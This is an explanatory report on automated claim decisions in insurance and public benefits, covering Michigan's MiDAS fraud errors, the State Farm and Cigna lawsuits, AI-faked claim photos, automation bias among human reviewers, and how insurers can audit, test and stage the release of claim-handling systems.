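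MiDAS selected cases for investigation, and from October 1, 2013, to August 31, 2015, it also determined by itself that some people had committed fraud. The agency called this process auto-adjudication. The State of Michigan's *Wrongful Unemployment Class Action Settlement Deadlines Approach in Early April* (2023) gives these dates.

The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state reviewed some of these cases and found the system had been wrong in 93% of them. Some people had more than one case, which may be why Bridge Michigan gives a figure of 40,000 people.

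The agency published more detail in May 2017. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency Making Progress in Reviewing Insurance Fraud Determinations* (2017) separates two groups:

- The computer alone had decided more than 20,000 cases, which the agency reviewed in 2016. The 93% error rate appears to come from this group.
- In roughly 28,000 other cases, the computer had identified the supposed fraud but staff had some involvement. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%.

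Together, these figures imply about 25,000 wrong fraud findings by that date, with nearly half of the second group still to be reviewed. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and staff still endorsed thousands of false accusations.

A 92% error rate is also cited, but it covers only cases that were appealed. A February 2016 state audit found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency's own review is better evidence because it did not depend on who appealed. A reversal does not prove that the person was entitled to every payment, though, since someone can be overpaid by mistake without committing fraud.

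The last row of the earlier table shows that a fairly accurate model can also be wrong about 93% of the claims it flags if fraud is rare enough. But Michigan's errors often had a more basic cause. In 72% of the reversals in the second group, the problem involved quarterly wages that the agency had averaged. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. If the agency spreads her wages evenly, she appears to earn $500 every week, including the eight when she reported no work. Anyone could find the mistake by asking her employer for her last day of work.

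Michigan law at the time allowed the agency to demand repayment of the benefits, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest. Someone accused of wrongly collecting $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest. Innocent people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The agency also took money from people before they had a fair chance to respond. A second audit, in April 2016, found that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused proper notice, which kept them from appealing on time.

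The agency stopped auto-adjudication in August 2015 and left fraud decisions to trained staff. In 2017, the state agreed to broad reforms. Compensation took much longer: Grant Bauserman and others sued in 2015, and the state fought the case until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that they could seek money for violations of their constitutional right to due process. Three months later, the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement. The Court of Claims gave final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

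More than 3,000 people could share the settlement money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers. That is about one person for every eight wrong findings. The settlement excluded people if the state first took money from them before a certain date (Michigan Public, 2022). One of the lawyers told Bridge Michigan that every class member would receive more than they had lost.

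Michigan later had trouble with fraud investigations that stayed open. Criminals stole billions from the state's unemployment system during the pandemic, and the agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022. About 800,000 were still open at the end of that period, and the agency had not paid the claim in nearly 80% of those, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site run by the Mackinac Center. Many of the unpaid claims may have come from criminals, so we can't tell from this figure how many honest people were waiting. Any honest claimants went without the money while their cases stayed open, just as they would have after a denial.

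### How private insurance differs

Some of what happened in Michigan could not happen in the same way at a private insurer. A state agency can impose penalties and take tax refunds, while an insurer that wants its money back generally has to ask for it or sue. Most of the harm from a false fraud flag in private insurance therefore comes from delayed or refused payments.

The legal protection also differs because constitutional due process binds the government but not private insurers such as State Farm or Allianz. Bauserman's case established that people in Michigan can usually recover money from the state when its officers violate their constitutional rights, as the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* explains. A private insurer's customer has to rely on the policy, the insurer's duty of good faith and the state's insurance code.

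Private insurers also face less public scrutiny. Michigan's error rate is known because state auditors and the agency reviewed thousands of cases and published the results. No private insurer has published a comparable review of its fraud flags, so nobody outside the industry can say whether three in four is too high or too low.

### *Huskey v. State Farm*

In an Illinois lawsuit, two Black homeowners, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, allege that State Farm's claims software flags Black customers' claims for extra scrutiny more often than white customers' claims. Huskey sued in December 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, a federal civil rights law, and Wynn joined the case in March 2023. They allege disparate impact, meaning that a policy that does not mention race unjustifiably disadvantages one racial group. They do not allege that anyone meant to discriminate.

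The most direct comparison is between Wynn and a white neighbor who was also a State Farm customer. In March 2022, a storm tore the roof membrane off Wynn's townhouse and the three attached to it. She and the neighbor filed claims on the same day for similar damage. According to the complaint, Wynn had to provide more documents and estimates, dealt with State Farm employees at least 50 times, and waited about three months longer than her neighbor. State Farm also allegedly covered less of her repairs.

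The statistical evidence comes from a 2021 YouGov survey of State Farm customers in six Midwestern states, 648 of them white and 151 Black:

| Customers' reported experience | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer paid within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Insurer asked for extra paperwork | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more interactions with employees | 49% | 58% |

The paperwork gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because there were few Black respondents. By a rough calculation, it is between 9 and 27 percentage points. The survey also relies on customers' memories, and it is unclear from the complaint whether the researchers allowed for differences in the size or type of loss. If Black respondents had more roof claims, for example, that could explain some of the extra paperwork.

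The survey records what happened to customers but not whether a model had flagged them, so it provides no direct evidence about software. Adjusters could have caused the same gap. The plaintiffs infer the cause from what is known about algorithms in general and from State Farm's dealings with software vendors.

State Farm disputes the survey's methods and the application of the Fair Housing Act to claims handling. Its most important factual reply, in the parties' *Joint Initial Status Report* (2023), is that neither woman's claim "was even screened for fraud". If that is right, a fraud score cannot explain what happened to them, though a tool that sorts simple claims from complex ones still might.

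In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed part of the case and let one claim under the Fair Housing Act continue (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2023). At that stage, she had to assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and decide only whether they were plausible. She also found, for the time being, that the federal law that leaves insurance regulation to the states did not block the suit, because Illinois also bans racial discrimination by insurers.

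It is still unsettled whether the software exists. In February 2024, a magistrate judge limited the first round of evidence gathering to any tools State Farm uses to separate suspicious or complex claims from simple ones. He noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". In January 2025, another magistrate judge granted State Farm's request for a protective order and denied most of the plaintiffs' request for more evidence (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025).

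The parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, and the court had not certified a class, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. Nobody has proved the alleged disparity or its cause. Federal regulators are unlikely to pursue the question, because the US housing department said in September 2025 that it would prioritize intentional discrimination over disparate impact, according to NCLC's *Comments To HUD on DI Proposal* (2026). That policy does not prevent private lawsuits like this one.

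An insurer can examine its own flags before the case is decided. Most insurers do not record race, but they can estimate it from census data and compare how often each group is flagged, how long its claims take, and how often investigators confirm fraud. If investigators confirm fraud in 25% of flagged claims from one group and 10% from another, the model probably flags the second group too readily. The plaintiffs want the court to order State Farm to monitor or audit its tools in this way, according to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*.

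### AI-generated photos and documents

Small claims are especially exposed to fake evidence because an insurer may pay them based on a photograph and an invoice, both of which are now easy to fabricate. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) notes that current image models can produce photorealistic pictures of the kind insurers rely on.

The published figures suggest a real problem but do not measure it well. The data company Verisk surveyed 1,000 US consumers and 300 insurance claims professionals between December 2025 and January 2026. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026) reports that 36% of consumers would consider digitally altering a claim photo or document, including 55% of Gen Z and 12% of baby boomers. Of the claims professionals, 98% said AI editing tools were increasing fraud.

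Verisk sells services to insurers, so it benefits if they worry about fraud. Its consumer question also covered minor changes. Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* refers to a "small, rule-bending edit", and considering one is very different from submitting an invented claim.

Insurers' own totals have a different weakness, because they don't separate AI-enabled fraud from other fraud. The British insurer Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims in 2025, worth £233 million, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026). The total covers all kinds of suspected fraud and includes brands that Aviva had recently bought. It averages about £12,700 a claim, so a large share of the money was probably not in small photo claims. Another British insurer, Admiral, recorded 71% more fraud in 2025 than in 2024 and partly blamed AI, according to Thomas's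 BBC report *Fake damage and imaginary watches*.

The only estimate specific to AI comes from Gen Re, which insures other insurers. It put US cases of AI-assisted insurance fraud at fewer than 20,000 in 2022 and more than 80,000 in 2025, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Gen AI Fuels Insurance Fraud Arms Race*. Nobody can count the fakes that insurers missed, so the true number could be much higher. Some of the increase may come from insurers looking harder for fraud.

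Sending every photograph to an adjuster would not solve this. Even highly trained experts struggle to recognize manipulated images, according to Milliman's *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*. Detection software, like any other fraud model, can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If 20 of 1,000 photographs are fake, a detector that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the rest produces about 29 false alarms. Phones also sharpen and brighten pictures automatically, which could make a genuine photograph look altered.

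It is usually better to check something other than the picture. Admiral found two claims with the same damaged Land Rover but different number plates, one of them generated by AI. Comparing new images with those in old claims can expose this kind of reuse, even when each image looks realistic. For a damaged floor, an adjuster can phone the plumber at a number from a public directory or ask the owner to show the room on a video call, which an honest owner can do in five minutes.

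Proof that someone edited a photograph does not settle the claim, because the owner may have invented the damage, exaggerated it, or only removed a family member from the picture. Many policies let the insurer refuse a claim over a material misrepresentation. In the UK, the Supreme Court held in *Versloot Dredging* (2016) that an insurer could not reject a valid claim because of a lie that made no difference to it. An adjuster therefore has to work out what the edit changed and ask the owner about it.

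### Claims just below the value limit

Once people know a fixed value limit, they have a reason to claim slightly less than it. If a home insurer pays claims up to $1,500 without human review, a dishonest claimant will prefer an invented bill of $1,450 to one of $1,600. Customers and contractors can learn the limit by noticing which claims take minutes and which take weeks.

The insurer can look for this in its own figures. Suppose it would usually expect about 190 claims between $1,400 and $1,500 and 180 between $1,500 and $1,600, but it receives 320 and 90. The lower band has 130 more claims than expected and the upper one has 90 fewer. Many claimants have probably moved from above the limit to below it, and fast payment may have attracted the remaining 40 as new claims.

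This pattern does not show that any particular claim is false. A contractor may take $60 off a bill so that a customer gets the money the same day, and the discount costs the insurer nothing. Flagging every claim above $1,400 would punish those customers and create a new threshold at $1,400.

Random checks work better because a claim of any amount can be reviewed. The insurer could check 5% of small claims and raise the share gradually with claim size, reaching 50% just below $1,500. Cutting a bill from $1,550 to $1,450 would then lower the chance of review from 100% to about 50%.

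A low rate of checking does little to deter a single false claim. With a 5% chance of a check, an invented $1,450 claim still brings in about $1,378 on average if the insurer does nothing more than refuse the false claims it catches. Repeated fraud is much riskier, because a group that submits 20 false claims has a 64% chance that the insurer will check at least one, and the insurer may be able to trace the other 19 through the phone numbers and bank accounts in that claim.

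The random checks also catch some of the fraud that the model misses. In the example of 10,000 claims, 40 of the 9,350 unflagged claims are fraudulent. Checking 5% of the unflagged claims would find only about two of those 40, so the insurer would need several months of results to estimate how much fraud gets through. (A later section covers the design of such audits.) The insurer should also tell customers that it picks some claims at random, because checks deter fraud only if people know about them. An honest claimant will also take a request for a video call better if the letter says the claim was picked at random.

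## Whether human reviewers catch the errors sent to them

A referral only helps if the reviewer notices when the system is wrong. The best-known evidence that reviewers may not notice comes from PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a process at Cigna, a large US health insurer.

Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it considers each one medically necessary. When a doctor bills for something on the list, software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, a doctor who can sign the denial.

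ProPublica investigated PxDx with another news organization, The Capitol Forum, and published the results in March 2023. According to internal company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and added that 50 denials took 10 seconds.

The doctors' individual totals make such speeds plausible. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had spent eight hours a day on nothing else, the roughly 40 working days in those months would have allowed less than 10 seconds per claim.

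One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for bone pain. The test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it, saying it was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found that he had needed the test, and Cigna paid.

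Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. PxDx made denying them cheap. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

According to Cigna, PxDx applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and the company automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. Patients have already had the treatment by the time the claim is processed, and doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill patients for the denied amount.

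All of this could be true even if the reviews were worthless. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the PxDx claims, Cigna paid about 4.7 million others in the same two months without a doctor's review. That may have been a good use of software, but it doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the claims they denied.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. It said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. But the software had already compared the codes with the policy, and a doctor who repeats that comparison cannot find a mistake if the missing fact is in the patient's medical record, as it was for van Terheyden.

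Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system to issue the denials. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage he had to assume that the patients' factual allegations were true. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

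Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to coverage. He also dismissed the remaining claims of three of the six patients because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not handled their bills. The surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duty to follow the plans' terms and violated California's unfair competition law.

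By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the patients to request class certification, with briefing on the request to end in March 2027. At that time, the trial was set for November 30, 2027. The court had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

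In January 2026, Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told a House committee that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cordani's statement is consistent with everything ProPublica reported, because matching codes against a list requires no AI. An unchecked denial affects a patient the same way whether or not AI was involved, but the distinction may matter legally, since Florida's HB 527 would have required an independent analysis only when AI assisted with a claim.

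### How careful review turns into routine approval

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, described the general problem before the Cigna story appeared. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggested that people often cannot. Requiring a reviewer can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

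Law professor Daniel Schwarcz told KFF Health News that most of the state bills he had seen on AI in health insurance require a person to sign off without specifying what that means, and that people tend to become lazy about it over time.

Some of this is a natural response to a system that is usually right. Suppose an adjuster reviews denials proposed by a system that is right 95% of the time. On average, the adjuster sees 19 correct denials for every wrong one, and each check that finds no error makes the next one seem less necessary.

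Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when their workload is heavy. An adjuster who spends 15 minutes on each file can review 32 in an eight-hour day. If the insurer assigns 96, the adjuster has five minutes for each. TechSpot reports that employment of US claims adjusters fell by 21% between May 2025 and May 2026. If the number of claims that need a person had stayed the same, each remaining adjuster would have about 27% more of them.

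Disagreeing with the system also usually takes more effort than agreeing. An adjuster might approve a denial with one click but have to write a paragraph to overrule it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work.

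An adjuster who sees the system's answer first may also read the file differently. After reading "gradual leak, 96% confidence", the adjuster may take dark stains on the skirting board as confirmation and never ask whether the stains were already there when the owners bought the house.

Managers can add to the pressure through the targets they set. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, though Cigna says they had no incentive to deny claims. The patients suing over nH Predict are seeking similar evidence about how UnitedHealth evaluated its staff. However, in an experiment with 180 people, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that a different incentive scheme significantly reduced overreliance on AI advice.

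Finally, the reviewer may lack the authority to overturn the decision. If an adjuster can confirm a denial alone but needs a manager's approval to pay the claim, the adjuster can only delay a wrong denial.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

The clearest numbers come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

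| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Some of those mammograms may have been hard, and these figures do not show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a study of 223 health professionals, includes that comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their diagnoses, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

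This matters because an insurer's reviewers are there to catch wrong recommendations. If they do well only when the system is right, their overall accuracy can be high even though they prevent few errors. Suppose 95% of a system's denials are correct, and the reviewers agree with all of those but catch only one in five of the wrong ones. They reach the right decision 96% of the time, one percentage point better than the system alone.

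The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fit their jobs, while many of the other studies used paid online participants with little reason to be careful. Adjusters may therefore be less prone to the bias, although the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work.

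*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors in real consultations who received AI-assisted reports had copied the AI's assessments into their own notes. The researchers could not reliably distinguish these notes from other doctors' notes, so the doctors had apparently kept using their own judgment. This comparison does not measure how many AI mistakes they caught.

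### When AI advice improves a review

The study closest to claims work is about court staff reviewing debt lawsuits. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can order payment by default, but in California its staff must first check that the debt buyer has submitted the required evidence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an AI assistant for this task. It checks each legal requirement, recommends an answer, and highlights the passages in the original documents that support that answer.

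In a controlled experiment with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those who worked alone. The gains were largest for requirements that took a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62%. The students had more time and resources than court staff, so an overworked reviewer might check the highlighted passages less carefully.

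The highlighted passages were probably important to this result. Earlier research found that an AI's explanations can make people more likely to accept its mistakes, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the whole task alone. An adjuster can quickly check a highlighted line in a plumber's report, but not a fluent paragraph about why the leak was probably gradual.

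People and AI can also do better together than either does alone. In a quiz experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly. The people alone got slightly more than a third right, and the best AI on each team would have got about three quarters. The players could compare answers from more than one AI system, which an adjuster reviewing a single recommendation cannot do.

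Good advice does little to help people who cannot tell when to take it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

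### Errors that people make without AI

AI-assisted review should in fairness be compared with actual human review, which also misses errors. Worledge and colleagues also audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had already granted the debt buyer a judgment without the researchers' assistance. They found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused, and 10% had a different problem that should have reduced the amount. The researchers estimated that the court's attorneys had about four minutes for each file, which averaged 55 pages. Law students who assessed the same files for the audit took about 14 minutes each.

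*AI-Based Claims Handling* (Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand, 2025) compared language models with human clerks on standardized exam cases and also tested the models on simulated and real claims. The models were almost perfect on simple claims and up to 94% accurate on more complex ones, and they often did better than people. Removing AI from claims handling could therefore lead to more mistakes.

Stanford researchers reported that no study had compared rates of wrongful health insurance denials in reviews with and without AI, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *'Risks of supercharged flaws' persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*.

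### What a real review requires

The most useful change is to have the adjuster record a decision, with a reason, before the system shows its own. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces overreliance. The software can still find the relevant policy clause and invoice line beforehand, as long as it hides its proposed outcome until then.

The record also lets an insurer measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a measure based on cases in which wrong AI output overturned a person's correct first judgment. If an adjuster reviews 100 claims on which the system is wrong, gets 70 right at first, and then switches to the system's answer on 21 of those 70, the adjuster has abandoned 30% of the correct judgments. An insurer that records only the final decisions cannot distinguish those 21 errors from the 30 that the adjuster would have made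 anyway.

Reviewers take longer when they decide a claim before seeing the AI's recommendation, so an insurer may not want them to do this for every referral. The insurer should at least require it for denials and large reductions, where mistakes do the most harm.

The adjuster also has to open the evidence. The claims system can block a denial until the reviewer has opened the documents it depends on, such as the photographs, the repair invoice and the policy clause. For a medical denial, these must include the patient's record. Because a reviewer can open a document without reading it, the insurer could also ask the reviewer to mark the passage that decided the claim. A supervisor can then check in a minute whether the passage supports the decision.

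Insurers can use the time spent on each file to identify reviews too short to be real. An insurer can time experienced adjusters as they carefully decide a sample of claims without AI, then look into any review that takes less than, say, a quarter of their usual time. If they usually need 12 minutes, the insurer would check denials made in under three minutes, and could conclude that nobody reviewed a claim denied in two seconds. A long time proves little, since the adjuster may have left the file open during lunch. The insurer also should not make the benchmark a required minimum, because reviewers would learn to wait before clicking.

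### Why the overrule rate is not enough

Insurers can easily count how often reviewers overrule the system, and it is tempting to treat the result as a measure of quality. These invented examples, each with 1,000 proposed denials, show why it is not one:

| System and reviewers | Wrong denials proposed | Denials overruled | Wrong denials caught | Right denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
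| Poor system, careless reviewers | 200 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Poor system, careful reviewers | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Fair system, reviewers who overrule at random | 50 | 200 | 10 | 190 |

The first two insurers both have an overrule rate of 2%, but one catches every wrong denial and the other misses 180. The last two both have a rate of 20%, but reviewers at the final insurer mostly overruled denials that were right.

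People can improve on an AI's accuracy even when they rarely depart from its answers. In the quiz experiment, only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI answers, yet the teams were more accurate than the AI.

A high overrule rate can also reflect what reviewers think their managers want to see. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) tested workers who received recommendations from an AI that was 85% accurate. When their reliance on the AI was private, 24.7% of them did better than the AI alone. When a human resources specialist could see how much they relied on it, the share fell to 18.5%. An insurer that publishes each adjuster's overrule rate might similarly encourage adjusters to reject good advice to look independent.

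The rate is more useful as a warning. If it falls from 6% to 1% within a few months, either the system has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking, and the insurer needs another measure to find out which.

### Planted test cases

A planted test case is a claim with a known answer that the insurer mixes into a reviewer's normal work. Dratsch and colleagues did something similar when they gave radiologists 12 wrong suggestions. Airport security uses the same idea, projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. No insurer appears to have published results from planted claims, so how well they work in insurance is unknown.

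An insurer could build the tests from closed claims, with names and dates changed. Two senior adjusters would first decide each claim separately, and the insurer would keep only the claims they agree on. It would then attach a wrong recommendation to each, preferably a mistake the system has made before, such as one found on appeal. Obvious mistakes, like an invoice for a different house, would make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are.

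Some of the planted recommendations must be right, because otherwise a reviewer who overruled everything would get a perfect score. The insurer also has to make sure a test can never trigger a payment or a letter. It should tell reviewers that tests exist, but not which files are tests.

Suppose a team receives 20 wrong recommendations in a month and catches 12. Its catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. After ten such months, with 120 caught out of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. One adjuster may see only four tests a month, so the results measure the whole team's catch rate much more precisely than any individual's.

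The insurer can also use the catch rate to calculate the reviewer error rate for the earlier cost formula, as long as it also counts any correct denials that reviewers reverse. The real error rate may be higher than the tests suggest, because planting errors makes them more common than usual and probably keeps reviewers more alert.

If the team catches few of the planted errors, the insurer should first look at the review conditions. It can hide the recommendation from half of the reviewers until they have decided, or give that half twice as long, and compare the two halves on the same test cases. If neither change helps, the insurer should stop letting the system propose that type of denial and give adjusters the file without a recommendation.

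## Testing the automated path and changing the thresholds

Planted test cases show how well people check the claims that reach them. Nobody checks the claims an insurer pays automatically, so the insurer has to test the system before it starts paying and keep sampling its payments afterwards.

### Four stages of release

Lonkar recommends starting with "shadow mode", in which the software produces outputs that have no effect, and giving it real decisions step by step. Suppose a home insurer wants to pay burst-hose claims automatically when a plumber's report identifies the broken hose. It could use four stages:

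| Stage | What the system does | What the insurer measures | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Decides closed claims again | Wrong payments, missed exclusions, share of claims it would pay | An error rate above the limit, or any missed injury |
| Silent running | Decides new claims, but only the adjusters' decisions count | The same, plus breakdowns and missing documents | The same, or clearly worse results than in the replay |
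| Limited release | Pays up to $500 in one state, and a person reviews every payment the next day | Duplicate payments, reopened claims, complaints | Any duplicate payment, or several errors with one cause |
| Wider release | Pays up to $1,500 in more states | Errors in a random audit sample | Audit results that do not support an error rate within the limit |

As with confidence thresholds, the insurer should set these limits before it sees the errors.

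The replay must use only what the insurer knew on the day the system would have decided the claim. A closed file may contain an adjuster's note such as "covered, pay $1,400", and a system that reads the note will look almost perfect. Lonkar warns against testing on documents too similar to those used to build the system, such as invoices from the same supplier. The insurer can avoid this by reserving the invoices of some plumbers, and files from the most recent months, for the test.

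Running the system silently on new claims exposes problems that replaying closed files cannot. A new claim may contain only one photograph and no invoice, whereas by the time a file is closed, someone has obtained the missing documents. Adjusters should not see the system's answers at this stage, because the insurer needs their independent decisions for comparison.

Limited release tests the payment itself. If the connection to the bank fails and the system retries, the customer may get paid twice, so Lonkar's design requires that a repeated attempt have no further effect. The insurer should then raise the value limit or add a state, but not both at once, so that it can tell what caused any new errors.

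### Adjusters' past decisions are an imperfect standard

In a replay, the insurer compares the system's decisions with those of adjusters, who also make mistakes. Suppose the system would have paid 1,200 of the closed claims, and its decision differs from the adjuster's in 60 of them. Two senior adjusters re-examine those 60 and find that the system was right in 40 and the original adjuster in 15. They cannot settle the other five.

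They also need to check claims on which the system and the adjuster agreed, since both may have been wrong. They re-examine a random 200 of these 1,140 claims and find four errors, which suggests about 23 in the whole group. The system therefore made about 38 errors, a rate of 3.2%. The insurer would have calculated 5% if it had counted every disagreement as an error, and 1.25% if it had re-examined only the disagreements.

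Matching past decisions is least useful as a test where those decisions were poor. Illinois examiners criticized Lemonade's handling of pet claims for missing invoice items, and a system that copied that handling perfectly would have missed the same items.

The five unsettled claims need separate treatment. Lonkar distinguishes disagreements caused by human error from those caused by unclear evidence, unclear instructions or a document that contradicts itself. If the evidence is unclear, there is no right answer to compare the system's decision with. The system should have referred those claims to a person, and the insurer can count how often it did.

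### The audit sample

Suppose the system is now in wider release. Of 10,000 claims a month, it pays 6,000 and refers 4,000, and adjusters find that its proposed decision was wrong in 400 of the referred claims, or 10%. The error rate among the 6,000 payments should be lower, because the routing rule keeps the easier claims, but adjusters cannot tell from the referrals whether it is 0.1% or 5%.

To find out, the insurer picks some of the 6,000 payments at random, and a human auditor decides each of those claims from the original documents without seeing what the system paid. The auditor should also phone the plumber or the owner in some cases, because a complete and consistent file can still be false. Payments do not have to wait for the audit.

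If the true error rate is 1%, each audited claim has a 99% chance of being correct. The chance that 300 independent claims are all correct is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%. An insurer that audits 300 claims and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. For any number of claims *n* without an error, the exact upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

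which is 0.99% for 300 claims. A good approximation is 3 divided by *n*, known as the rule of three.

| Claims audited | Errors found | True error rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

At $50 each, 300 audits cost $15,000, while reviewing all 6,000 payments would cost $300,000. But an error rate of just under 1% would mean almost 60 wrong payments a month. Lonkar calculates that the insurer would need 2,995 audits without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

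The calculation assumes that auditors notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the upper limit after 300 clean audits rises from 1% to about 1.24%. The insurer can estimate the share of errors auditors notice by planting known errors among the audited claims. The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent. If 300 invoices come from only ten plumbers, the system may have read just ten layouts, and the sample is much weaker evidence than 300 independent claims would be.

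### Adjusting for unequal checks

The random fraud checks described earlier can also count as audits, as long as the insurer adjusts for checking some claims more often than others. Suppose it checks 5% of 5,000 small payments (250) and finds two errors. It also checks 50% of the 1,000 payments just below the value limit (500) and finds 25 errors.

Adding these up gives 27 errors in 750 claims, or 3.6%, which far overestimates the overall error rate because the sample contains so many of the larger claims. The error rate is 0.8% among the small payments and 5% among the larger ones. Applied to all 6,000 payments, those rates give 40 errors among the small payments and 50 among the larger ones, for an overall rate of 1.5%. The separate rates are more useful than the overall one because they show that the insurer should lower the value limit.

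### Rare groups

Suppose 2% of the automatic payments go to customers who file in Spanish. A random sample of 300 payments will include about six of theirs. Even if the system gets 20% of Spanish claims wrong, all six will be right about one time in four. If all six are right, an auditor can conclude only that the error rate for this group is probably below 39%.

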